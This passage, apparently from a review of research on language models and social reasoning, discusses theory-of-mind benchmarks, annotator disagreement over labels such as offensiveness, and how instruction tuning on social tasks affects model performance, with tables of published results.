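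GPT-3 scored 55% on Social IQa with up to 35 worked examples, more than 30 points below the human score. It often answered for the wrong person. When Aubrey earned extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, GPT-3 predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a holiday, which is what Aubrey might want. Sap and colleagues suggest that most written text follows one main character and leaves out what its readers already know, so a model trained on it sees few examples of other people's points of view.

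On ToMi, GPT-3 correctly answered 90% to 100% of the factual questions about where an object was, but at most 60% of the questions about where someone believed it was. Guessing would get 50% of the belief questions right.

In March 2023, Sap and colleagues added a zero-shot test of tuned OpenAI models on 400 questions from each set. Tuning helped on Social IQa. With answers scored by likelihood, GPT-3 got 45%, text-davinci-002 got 53%, and text-davinci-003, which was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, got 55%. When the models had to reply with the letter of an option, text-davinci-003 got 60%, GPT-3.5 got 67%, and GPT-4 got 79%, within 10 percentage points of the human score. text-davinci-002 did no better than chance in that format, though its 53% under likelihood scoring suggests it could judge many of the same situations. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's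 training data included some material from a collection that contains these Social IQa questions, so memorization may have raised its score.

On ToMi, a test of theory of mind, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 17 and 19 points higher overall than GPT-3, but the improvement came only from the factual questions. On the belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 60% and GPT-4 scored 59%.

Even those scores may not reflect any grasp of beliefs. In the full ToMi set, 778 of the 1,342 belief questions are about a character who saw the object move and so knows where it is. A program that always names the object's current location would get 58% right without considering anyone's beliefs. Separate scores for characters who saw the move and those who missed it would reveal this problem, which a single score hides.

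### Eleven models and 73 children

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, gave four base models and seven tuned ones the same tests as 73 Dutch and international schoolchildren. The younger group was aged 7 to 8 and the older group 9 to 10. There were three tests:

- **Sally-Anne**, in a simple version like the cake story and a harder one about what one character thinks another believes.
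- **Strange Stories**, with white lies, sarcasm, pranks and a double bluff. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is happy with them.
- **Imposing Memory**, with true-or-false questions about longer chains of belief, such as whether Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where the shop was.

In the first two, models and children also had to explain their answers, and the explanation counted for two of the three points.

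No base model matched the children's average score across all tests, but the largest tuned models exceeded it. GPT-4 scored far above the other models and was almost perfect on Strange Stories. On a previously unpublished version of Imposing Memory, nearly every model other than GPT-4 scored below the children.

The children's scores were sometimes a low standard for comparison. The children had to read the stories on a screen and type their explanations, and the younger group averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the simple Sally-Anne story. Three of the four base models scored higher on that story.

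van Duijn and colleagues offer an explanation for the lead of the tuned models. Children grow up being rewarded for communicating cooperatively, which includes considering what the other person knows and wants. Tuning similarly rewards answers that suit the person asking. It may therefore strengthen a model's capacity to take another's perspective, as well as teaching it to answer in the right form.

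The study supports this idea only weakly. Its definition of instruction tuning includes training on human preferences, and the models differ in size and developer. The base models also had to complete sentences instead of answering questions. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that base models may be capable of more than the tests showed. The study tested both base and tuned versions of Falcon, and the result was the opposite of what the idea predicts. The tuned version, with 7 billion parameters, failed every question of the harder Sally-Anne type, and the base version did better. A model this small may be a poor test of the effect, but tuning it on cooperative conversation was not enough to produce the effect.

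A fairer test would tune one copy of a base model on helpful conversation and another on an equal amount of something like school mathematics. If the idea is right, the first copy should do better on belief stories even after both have learned the answer format.

### Altered false-belief stories

A story test measures theory of mind only if a model can't pass it in some easier way. The Sally-Anne story has appeared in many books and articles since the 1980s, so a model may have learned the answer along with the story. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, raises this worry about a 2024 finding that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on irony.

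Memorised wording is only part of the problem. A model could also have learned a rule that works for every story of the type, such as "the character looks in the first place mentioned". Changing the names and objects would not catch it. Changing who knows what would, as in these versions of the cake story:

| What happens while Tom is out | Where Tom will look | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|
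| Ana moves the cake from the cupboard to the fridge | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Ana moves the cake and sends Tom a message about it | Fridge | Cupboard |
| Ana moves the cake and then moves it back | Cupboard | Cupboard |

Only the second version separates the rule from an understanding of Tom's beliefs.

Michal Kosinski had concluded that language models could pass theory-of-mind tests about as well as nine-year-olds. In response, Ullman (2023) made changes of this kind to Kosinski's stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, so that the character no longer had a false belief. One change made a container transparent. Someone who sees a closed tin labelled "biscuits" will expect biscuits even if it is full of buttons, but someone looking at a glass jar with the same label can see the buttons. These changes should make the question easier, but they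 led the models to fail.

Failing an altered story also doesn't prove that a model lacks a theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story incrementally to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often lacked the common-sense knowledge that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Such a model might reason correctly about what follows from a person's knowledge but start with a wrong assumption about what the person knows.

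Van Duijn and colleagues found that how much rewriting a story hurts performance varies between tests. They gave each model the original stories, versions with new names and objects, and completely new stories built on the same kind of misunderstanding. On the harder Sally-Anne task, even GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell well below the children when the stories were completely new. On Strange Stories, rewriting made almost no difference to the large tuned models, though it sharply lowered Flan-T5's scores. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that novels and forums are full of sarcasm and white lies but contain fewer examples of working out who saw which object move. If so, a model's success on belief puzzles is a poor guide to its success on sarcasm, and vice versa.

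These failures date from 2023 and early 2024, and later models may well handle the same stories. But the published alterations can end up in training data, so if a later model succeeds on them, researchers would need to test it on new alterations.

### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Even a model that reliably predicts what people will do may not use its predictions. For example, it might correctly report that a manager is annoyed, then draft a breezy reply that makes things worse. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that behaviour. The two usually go together in people, so psychologists can test the first and assume the second. The researchers argue that this assumption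 fails for language models.

They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. After a few rounds of "rock", a sensible player chooses "paper" every time. Riemer and colleagues measured play by regret, the reward a model gave up compared with the best possible play. Over T rounds, the average is

regret per round = (1/T) × Σₜ (best possible rewardₜ − actual rewardₜ)

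A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Perfect play has a regret of 0, and random play has a regret of 1 because it wins as often as it loses. The table also shows the regret each model would have had by playing the best reply to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret in actual play | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.039 |
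| Llama 2, 70 billion, base | 96.8% | 0.971 ± 0.067 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, chat | 92.1% | 0.857 ± 0.142 | 0.119 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion, base | 96.7% | 1.015 ± 0.044 | 0.049 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion, chat | 93.7% | 0.891 ± 0.173 | 0.095 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, base | 95.6% | 0.972 ± 0.039 | 0.066 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, chat | 94.3% | 0.904 ± 0.151 | 0.085 |

All six Llama models correctly predicted the partner's move more than 90% of the time, but then played almost at random. The chat versions predicted slightly worse than the base versions and played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues consider this natural because tuning shifts a model from predicting what comes next towards making decisions. The drop in prediction accuracy is clear, but the improvement in play is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals of the base and chat versions overlap at every model size.

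The game involves no emotions or hidden beliefs, and a program that only counts moves plays it well, so success would be weak evidence of theory of mind. Failure is more informative, because it shows that a model can make a correct prediction without acting on it. A later experiment supports this. Researchers told the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 what its partner was about to play, and its regret was still 0.238, almost three times that of the counting program.

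A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a newer model trained to reason before answering, reversed the pattern. Against a partner that never changed its move, its regret was only 0.074, although just 64% of its predictions were right. Against a partner whose moves depended on the previous round, its regret rose to 0.906.

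## Disputed answers and missing context

The story in a belief puzzle determines the answer, such as whether Tom will look in the cupboard. But the question of whether a remark is offensive may have no settled answer, because careful people read it differently. Researchers use the term "label variation" for disagreement among competent annotators that isn't just error. Instruction tuning normally trains a model towards a single answer, so label variation is one reason to expect smaller gains on social tasks. Missing context is another reason, and it can also cause annotators to disagree. If they don't know whether two people are friends, for example, they have to guess, and they may guess differently.

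### Ten annotators and one label

Suppose ten annotators read the comment "You're very articulate for an engineer". Six call it offensive and four don't. Most datasets would keep only the label "offensive".

Let p be the model's probability of "offensive" out of the two options. As with the rude email, a majority label pushes p towards 1, while all ten labels push it towards the annotators' split. The model computes p from an internal score z, with p = σ(z), and the slope of the loss with respect to z shows why:

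slope with the majority label = p − 1

slope with all ten labels = p − 0.6

Training moves z in the direction that lowers the loss. The first slope is negative for every p below 1, so training always pushes p up. The second slope is zero at p = 0.6, and above that training pushes p back down.

| Probability of "offensive" | Loss on the majority label | Average loss on all ten labels | Distance from the annotators' split |
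|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.39 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the last three rows, because all three models answer "offensive". Each would match an annotator drawn at random from the ten 60% of the time, the highest rate possible. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the lowest possible error on an item as 1 minus the share of annotators who chose the most common label, so the lowest error here is 0.4. A model that copied the split by answering "offensive" six times in ten would match a random annotator only 52% of the time. It would also match the majority label only 60% of the time, so an accuracy benchmark would rank it below a model that always answers "offensive".

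A model trained on one label per example can still learn to be uncertain. If it sees many similar remarks and can't distinguish them, its probability settles near the share of them labelled "offensive". If 60% of a population would call each remark offensive, that share would be 60% with one annotator per remark. Majority voting would raise it to 68% with panels of five, and to about 98% with panels of 101. A dataset with many annotators per item can therefore make a model more overconfident than a dataset with one, if its makers publish only the majority label.

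### Who calls a remark offensive

The split also depends on who the annotators are. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the United States rated 15 short posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed anti-Black views without swearing, such as a complaint that there is no white history month.

Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave these posts lower ratings for racism, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. Those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm gave higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.53. Race mattered less. On average, Black annotators rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators rated them 3.59. More conservative annotators were also more likely to see posts in African American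 English as toxic, although the posts chosen for this test contained no vulgar or anti-Black language.

These are correlations, and the strongest is expected, since someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. With 571 posts and 173 annotators, the associations for anti-Black posts were in the same direction but less consistent. The study still shows that much of the disagreement reflects people's beliefs rather than random carelessness.

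Recruitment can therefore decide a majority label. Suppose 80% of one group and 30% of another find the comment about the engineer offensive. On a panel with six members from the first group and four from the second, the expected vote is six to four that it is offensive. With two from the first group and eight from the second, the expected vote is four to six, and the label would probably reverse even though nobody had changed their mind. Project managers and clients also influence the labels. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that they often choose which values the labelling should favour.

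A classifier trained on such labels can reproduce one group's view. Sap and colleagues found that when Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, scored anti-Black posts, its scores were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale.

### The spread of answers after tuning

*Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (Lee, An and Thorne, 2023) was the first large test of whether tuned models reproduce human disagreement. It used entailment, which is not a social task, and datasets with 50 or 100 human labels for each pair of sentences. People disagreed so often that, in the dataset with 100 labels, the new majority label differed from the original published label for 22% of the pairs. Disputed answers therefore also occur outside social judgement, which makes them a weaker explanation for why tuning helps less with social judgement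 than with other tasks.

Lee and colleagues estimated each model's spread of answers from its token probabilities or from repeated samples. They measured its distance from the human spread as half the sum of the absolute differences, which ranges from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). On pairs from MultiNLI, the distance was 0.29 for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and 0.40 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Both models were more certain than people, especially text-davinci-003.

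On the 100 most disputed pairs, these distances rose to 0.36 and 0.49. Stable Vicuna had the smallest distance on those pairs, 0.24, but its predictions were uncertain for almost everything and it chose the majority label only 43% of the time. A good match on disputed pairs can therefore result from a lack of knowledge. The study tested no untuned versions of these models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the excess certainty.

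In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) made that before-and-after comparison with survey questions. The table gives their results for LLaMA and two models tuned from it, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is also 0 when two spreads are identical.

| Human answers | LLaMA | Alpaca | Tülu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey, United States | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
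| Opinion survey, Japan | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Opinion survey, Germany | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

For comparison, the American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart. Both tuned models moved away from the human answers in every row. The paper describes Alpaca and Tülu as trained with human feedback, but their developers used only instruction tuning. These rows are therefore unusually direct evidence that instruction tuning can reduce the match with human answers, and that the size of the effect depends on the tuning data.

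A larger comparison gave the same result for newer models. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested base and tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, most of them records of human answers. The tuned version was further from the target spread in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was the tuned Llama, which did better than its base version on a set of random draws from an urn. The tuned versions had been through their developers' full training after the base stage, so the losses can't be attributed to instruction tuning in particular.

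The base models' advantage was that their probabilities roughly matched the human spread of answers, but they often didn't answer the question. Only about half of their probability fell on permitted answers, and the researchers rescaled that half to add up to 1 before comparing it with the human spread. The tuned models nearly always gave a permitted answer, but with too much confidence in one of them.

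A model's answers can also vary less between samples while each answer covers more views. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) gave Llama 2 contested yes-or-no questions and collected five answers to each. The base version mostly argued for "yes" or "no", while the chat version more often presented both sides, and its answers varied less. For someone who wants advice about a delicate email, an answer that explains why some colleagues might take offence is probably more useful than one colleague's opinion picked at random, but such an explanation doesn't help when the task permits only "offensive" or "not offensive".

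### Training on the spread

If training on single labels causes the loss, training on the full spread of answers should repair it. Sorensen and colleagues tested this in *Spectrum Tuning* with data from more than 40 sources in which answers vary, such as different people's replies to the same survey question. They trained the base models on individual answers and went through the data only once, so a model had little chance to memorise each answer and did best by learning how often each kind occurs.

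The next table gives the average divergence from the target spread. Divergence is the square of Jensen–Shannon distance, so the numbers are smaller than those for LLaMA.

| Training after the base stage | Divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.083 |
| The developers' own tuning | 0.228 |
| Varied answers, about 38,800 sequences | 0.069 |
| The same data, with loss only on the first answer in each sequence | 0.067 |
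| Tasks with a correct answer, 3,900 sequences | 0.111 |
| Varied answers, 3,900 sequences | 0.086 |

The fourth row is close to ordinary instruction tuning, with a description, one answer, and a loss on that answer. It matched the target spread as well as any other version. The last two rows used equal amounts of data, and the tasks with a correct answer moved the models further from human variation. This is strong evidence that the problem is the training data, not instruction tuning as a method. But those tasks account for only a small part of the damage in the second row. The rest may come from the developers' larger datasets or their later training.

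In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) made a similar repair to a much smaller model, a tuned Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, by training it on the proportions of Americans who chose each answer to political survey questions. The average distance from the human proportions fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. Flattening all the model's probabilities by one fixed amount, without any training, reduced the distance to 0.17, so part of the error was general overconfidence and the rest concerned particular questions. However, models that Jo trained in a similar way on answers from the game show *Family Feud* became worse at creative tasks.

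*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant results for social classification. The researchers asked Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters for a label and a confidence score, and compared these with how the annotators split. They also trained one version on majority labels and another to give an explanation and a confidence score that reflected the disagreement. The last two columns are rough estimates, not results from the paper, for a program that always says 50% and for one that always picks the majority label with full confidence. These estimates are based on the average agreement in each dataset.

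| Distance from the split | Zero-shot | Majority labels | Disagreement included | Always 50% | Always right and certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Offensiveness | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Training on majority labels pushed many predictions towards 0 or 1, as the slope calculation predicts. On sarcasm and offensiveness, it still brought the model closer to the annotators on average, because the zero-shot model so often gave the wrong label a high probability. On sarcasm, the zero-shot model's predictions were further from the annotators' split than a constant prediction of 50%. Training on a single label therefore does harm mainly on disputed items, and a model that can't yet detect sarcasm has more to gain from learning the majority view.

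Including the disagreement lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.7% to 80.4% on offensiveness and by less than half a point on the other two tasks. Lu and colleagues reduced all three distances to 0.16 or less, and slightly raised accuracy, with further training that rewarded well-matched confidence.

### Asking a model to estimate the split

A model that always answers "offensive" may still be able to estimate how many people would disagree. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two ways of getting this estimate, using datasets on hate speech, emotion and preferences between chatbot replies. They either asked a model what share of annotators would choose a label, or asked for the most likely label ten times and counted the answers. On heavily disputed items, asking for the share directly gave the closer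 estimate in 98% of comparisons. Tests that sample labels can therefore underestimate how well a model can predict disagreement.

The estimates were still poor. The minority held between a third and a half of the labels in these items, so always estimating 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.17. The models' errors, averaged over model sizes, were between 0.19 and 0.29. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models were not told that the items were chosen for disagreement.

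Ni and colleagues also tested models that developers had trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the disputed items, these models beat ordinary tuned models built on the same base in only 18% of comparisons. Prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step helped them in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not the problem. In a sample of 40 items on which two of the models diverged, the reasoning-trained one usually assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the other considered how people from different backgrounds might react.

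These results are from 2025, and newer models may estimate disagreement better. But *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research from the same year in which the spread of models' labels still only partly matched human disagreement, to a degree that varied by model.

### Adding the missing context

Disagreement about the engineer could have two sources. Some annotators may have imagined a joke between friends, and others a slight from a manager. If they all learned that the speaker was an old friend, the split might move from 6–4 to 1–9. Or they might picture the same scene but disagree about whether such a compliment is insulting, in which case more context would change nothing. Researchers need to show both people and models the same remark with and without its context to tell these cases apart.

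Hu and colleagues came closest to testing whether context settles disputes when they removed the stories from their questions about irony and other non-literal remarks. But those questions had agreed answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

Models can still misjudge a reply when given the conversation around it. The sarcasm dataset that Lu and colleagues used includes the dialogue before each reply. With that dialogue in the prompt, Qwen 3 had a zero-shot macro-F1 of 0.49 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.52, about the same as random guessing. After training on majority labels, they scored 0.82 and 0.80. Both tests included the dialogue, so missing dialogue can't explain the low zero-shot scores. Both models are small by current standards, and a larger one might make better use of the dialogue.

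Tuned models can also fail to use information about a particular person. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues put a person's earlier answers in the prompt and had the model predict the next one. Across all their tests of this general kind, tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. The tuned models did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2 on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, which also included worked examples.

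Instruction tuning often reduced accuracy only slightly. Given up to 21 of a person's answers to the World Values Survey, the base version of Gemma 3 predicted the next answer correctly 42.1% of the time and the tuned version 40.4%. The difference in certainty was much greater. The base model's average loss was 1.50 and the tuned model's 4.10, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 22% and 2% for the answer the person gave. Evidence that a person held different views apparently did little to change the tuned model's predictions. If the same happens with a note that two colleagues always tease each other, the note will improve the model's judgement less than it should.

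A longer instruction could include written norms, which are easier to supply than private history. This objection is strongest for categories with a technical definition, such as the psychologists' scale of empathy, and weaker for disputed remarks. Ni and colleagues put the original annotation guidelines in every prompt, and the models still estimated the split among human annotators badly. Those annotators had probably worked from the same guidelines and disagreed anyway. Sap and colleagues chose to ask for personal opinions partly because earlier research had found large disagreement even among annotators who were given a definition of hate speech.

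A longer instruction can specify what a label means, and sometimes whose standard to apply. "Would the moderators of this forum remove the comment?" has a more definite answer than "Is it offensive?", provided the prompt includes the forum's rules and perhaps some past decisions. The answer reflects only the moderators' standard, so it doesn't settle the wider disagreement about what is offensive.

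### Disagreement that is error

Some annotators misread a comment or click the wrong button, and a majority vote is a sensible way to remove such mistakes. Inoshita estimated that annotators gave a label unrelated to the text, on average, about 15% of the time in a dataset of offensive posts and 26% in one of ironic posts. Correcting for this lowered the estimated unavoidable error on irony from at least 0.21 to about 0.14, so much of the raw disagreement was noise, but not all of it.

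Another check is whether disagreement can be predicted from the text of a comment, since careless clicks could not be. Ni and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small classifier, on the proportions of annotators choosing each label. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for hate speech but only 0.02 for preferences between chatbot replies, so disagreement about the replies may be mostly noise or depend on things the text doesn't show. Whether a single label discards information or removes errors therefore depends on the dataset.

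Small panels of annotators also introduce errors. If 60% of people would call a comment offensive, a majority of three randomly chosen annotators would still call it inoffensive 35% of the time. GoEmotions, a popular dataset of emotions in online comments, has about 3.4 annotators per comment. Some of the mistakes counted against a model on such data therefore depend on which annotators happened to be chosen.

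### Trained classifiers face the same labels

Supervised baselines learn from the same disputed labels, usually without the missing context, yet Ziems and colleagues found that they often score higher than zero-shot models. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with the argument.

Inoshita's figures for GoEmotions show how much of a classifier's error annotator disagreement can explain. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the best trained classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model given eight worked examples in its prompt, disagreed 53% of the time. At least a third of a typical trained classifier's error was unavoidable, and estimates of the share range from 38% to essentially all of it, depending on the statistical method. But the unavoidable error is the same for both systems, so it can't account for the gap between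 them.

Missing context may explain part of the gap between prompted models and trained classifiers, because a trained classifier can learn these annotators' habits while a prompted model has to guess at them. On this view, disagreement among annotators mainly limits how high any system can score.

A transfer test by Lu and colleagues suggests that local habits explain only part of the advantage. They trained Qwen 3 on majority labels for offensive posts and tested it on sarcasm, which used different texts and a different question. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.64, nearly half of the gain from training on the sarcasm data. Sarcastic and offensive items are both in the minority, so the model may partly have learned to answer "no" more often. Training on sentiment, where the two classes are equally common, raised the sarcasm score only to 0.52.

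## Training on social tasks

After training on offensive posts, Qwen 3 became better at detecting sarcasm, which was not in its training data. That would make sense if tuned models do badly at social judgement mainly because their training data contains few social tasks. Since 2023, several groups have tested this explanation by adding social tasks to the training data and trying the model on new ones, with very uneven results.

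### Links between social tasks

Choi and colleagues first measured which of SocKET's tasks help predict each other. They fine-tuned a small model on one task, had it predict the answers to another, and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the correct labels. They did this for every pairing of 55 tasks, all of SocKET except the three that require copying a phrase from the text.

The links were strong within offensiveness, within sentiment and emotion, and within the group that includes politeness and empathy. Politeness was also closely linked to offensive language. In one case, models trained on a different set of toxic comments were better at predicting abuse aimed at a person than the model trained on that task. Links were scarce within humour and sarcasm, and within trustworthiness. Learning to spot bragging, rumours or lies in a board game apparently gives a model little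 help with the other two, though all three may concern trust.

These correlations overstate how useful the links would be in practice. Choi and colleagues used absolute values, so a model that called every polite request rude and every rude one polite would count as perfectly linked to politeness. Also, some of the links among the offensiveness tasks are between different labels on the same comments.

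The researchers then trained models on several tasks at once before fine-tuning them on each target task.

| Category | Score with target task only | Change with its whole category first | Change with all of SocKET first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Humour and sarcasm | 0.76 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Sentiment and emotion | 0.64 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Other social factors | 0.67 | 0 | −0.01 |
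| Offensiveness | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

No category improved on average. Trustworthiness, where links were weak, fell the most, from 0.66 to 0.62, while offensiveness, where links were strong, did not fall.

This result is discouraging for anyone training a classifier, but it doesn't test instruction tuning. The models received no written instructions, and each one finished by training on labelled examples of the target task, often thousands of them, which left little for other tasks to add. Training on other tasks might help more when a model has no labelled examples of the target.

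### Socialite-Llama

Dey and colleagues tested that case with Socialite-Llama, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tuned on 20 social tasks. The tasks cover humour, offence, emotion, trustworthiness, empathy, politeness and intimacy, and each has a handwritten instruction. In early trials, using all 35,000 examples for each of four offensiveness tasks held back performance on politeness and on recognising whether two texts take the same side. The researchers therefore limited the largest tasks to 8,000 examples each, which left about 108,000 in total.

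They used low-rank adaptation with matrices of width 8, so training adjusted only 4.1 million parameters, about 0.06% of the model. Training took about 21 hours on two graphics processors, which they estimate would cost $33.60 to rent.

The researchers tested the model on new examples of the 20 trained tasks and on six related tasks. The table shows average macro-F1, calculated from their scores for the individual tasks.

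| Tasks | Untuned, no examples | Untuned, 15 examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trained tasks | 21.9 | 51.5 | 74.1 |
| Six related tasks | 23.7 | 52.9 | 50.9 |

On the trained tasks, tuning was worth more than 20 points over prompting with examples. On the related tasks, the average advantage disappeared:

tuned, no examples = (39.6 + 59.0 + 64.9 + 37.0 + 85.4 + 19.3) / 6 = 50.9

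untuned, 15 examples = (68.7 + 47.1 + 58.6 + 56.6 + 58.2 + 28.1) / 6 = 52.9

The first column of the table is a poor baseline. Without examples, untuned Llama 2 scored 1.2 on judging whether a request is polite. A program that always answered "polite" would score about 33 if the two classes were equally common, so nearly all of Llama 2's answers must have been unusable. Tuning improved the politeness score by 64 points over that baseline, but by 6 points over the untuned model's score with examples. The same problem affects some of the trained tasks, with untuned scores of 3.2 on intimacy and 4.8 on figures of speech.

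The averages also hide large differences between the six related tasks. Dey and colleagues considered the first three in this table closer to the training tasks than the last three.

| Related task | Untuned, 15 examples | Tuned, no examples | Tuned, 15 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 68.7 | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| Politeness of requests | 58.6 | 64.9 | 63.2 |
| Agreement between two texts | 28.1 | 19.3 | 39.5 |
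| Irony | 47.1 | 59.0 | 43.0 |
| Optimism | 56.6 | 37.0 | 62.2 |
| Complaints | 58.2 | 85.4 | 79.4 |

The paper reports that the tuned model outscored the untuned one on five of the six tasks, based on each model's best score with or without examples. The tuned model without examples beat the untuned model with examples on only three tasks.

The hate speech score fell by 29 points, although four of the 20 training tasks were about offence and should have made hate speech the easiest task to improve. Adding examples to the prompt hardly helped. All four training tasks label the same collection of posts, so the model may have learned that collection's broad idea of offence and applied it to hate speech, which is a narrower category. The wording of the instruction also affected the score. The researchers tried replacing the hate speech instruction with four instructions from training, and two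 raised the score while two lowered it.

The complaints score, however, was 27 points higher, although the researchers had judged that task less closely related. Without examples, the tuned model averaged 41 on the three closer tasks and 60 on the three more distant ones, compared with 52 and 54 for the untuned model with examples. Six tasks are too few to show that distant tasks gain more, but they do show that an expert's judgement of which tasks are related doesn't reliably predict which will improve.

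Results are much steadier when the target task is in the training mixture. Socialite-Llama matched or beat a DeBERTa trained on SocKET on 10 of 14 shared tasks, and both averaged about 76. An instruction-tuned model can therefore close the gap to a supervised baseline, but it does so through supervised training on the target tasks.

### One task or many

A developer with labelled examples of the target task can also train on that task alone. *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?* (Møller and Aiello, 2024) compared the options on 23 SocKET tasks, using two models that their developers had already tuned for general use. Its instruction tuning used 44 SocKET tasks, including the 23 test tasks, so none of these results measures transfer to an unseen task.

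| Method | Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Prompt with GPT-4's description of each label | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus the five most similar training examples | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuning on the target task | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Instruction tuning on all the tasks | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| The same, with varied instructions written by GPT-3.5 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

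For Llama 3, training on all the tasks was about five points better than training on the target task alone. For Llama 2, it was 22 points worse, though still better than a short prompt. Møller and Aiello suggest that Llama 3 handles varied data better because it has a larger vocabulary and was pretrained on about seven times as much text.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Dey and colleagues got good results from Llama 2. Their model, Socialite-Llama, had a macro-F1 of 85.4 on complaints without any training on the task, while Møller and Aiello's instruction-tuned Llama 2 was only 56% accurate after training on it. Unlike Dey and colleagues, Møller and Aiello started from the chat version, compressed it to save memory, went through the data once instead of up to seven times, and added a round of preference tuning. Any of these differences might have caused the poor result, so it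 is weak evidence against mixing social tasks.

The scores are also accuracies. Fine-tuning raised Llama 2's accuracy on abuse aimed at a person from 0.10 to 0.99, but such abuse is uncommon, so much of that rise could come from learning to answer "no". Instruction tuning on the mixture raised Llama 3's accuracy on irony from 0.54 to 0.89 but lowered it on the politeness of requests from 0.64 to 0.55.

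Developers often have only a few labelled examples. In *Instruction Tuning Vs. In-Context Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested six tuned models on five tasks, including detecting sarcasm, bragging and complaints. They used between 1 and 32 examples per class, and either put them in the prompt or trained the models on them, one task at a time. Prompting was about three points more accurate at every number of examples, averaging 65.7% against 62.0% at 32 per class. Neither method improved much with more examples.

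The training may have been too slight to have an effect. GLM4 scored between 79.8% and 79.9% on complaints whether it trained on 1 example per class or 32, as would be expected if training had barely changed it. Some of the prompting scores also reflect little skill. Baichuan2 reached 78.2% on sarcasm with a macro-F1 of 44.2, almost exactly what a program would get by always answering "not sarcasm". The comparison supports prompting over training when labels are very scarce, but it doesn't show that training on social tasks is ineffective.

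Developers can also combine tuning with examples in the prompt. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Examples Matter*, tuned Llama 3.1 to label emotions in conversations, with five similar labelled examples in every prompt. On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the weighted F1 was 78.7, compared with 69.5 after tuning without examples. On a second dataset, of acted conversations, adding examples raised the score from 71.7 to 92.7. This second gain seems inflated, because different actors performed some of the same scripts, so a retrieved example may contain nearly the same line as the test question, along with its label. In both experiments, the researchers tested the model on the same dataset they had tuned it on.

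### Written explanations of what a speaker means

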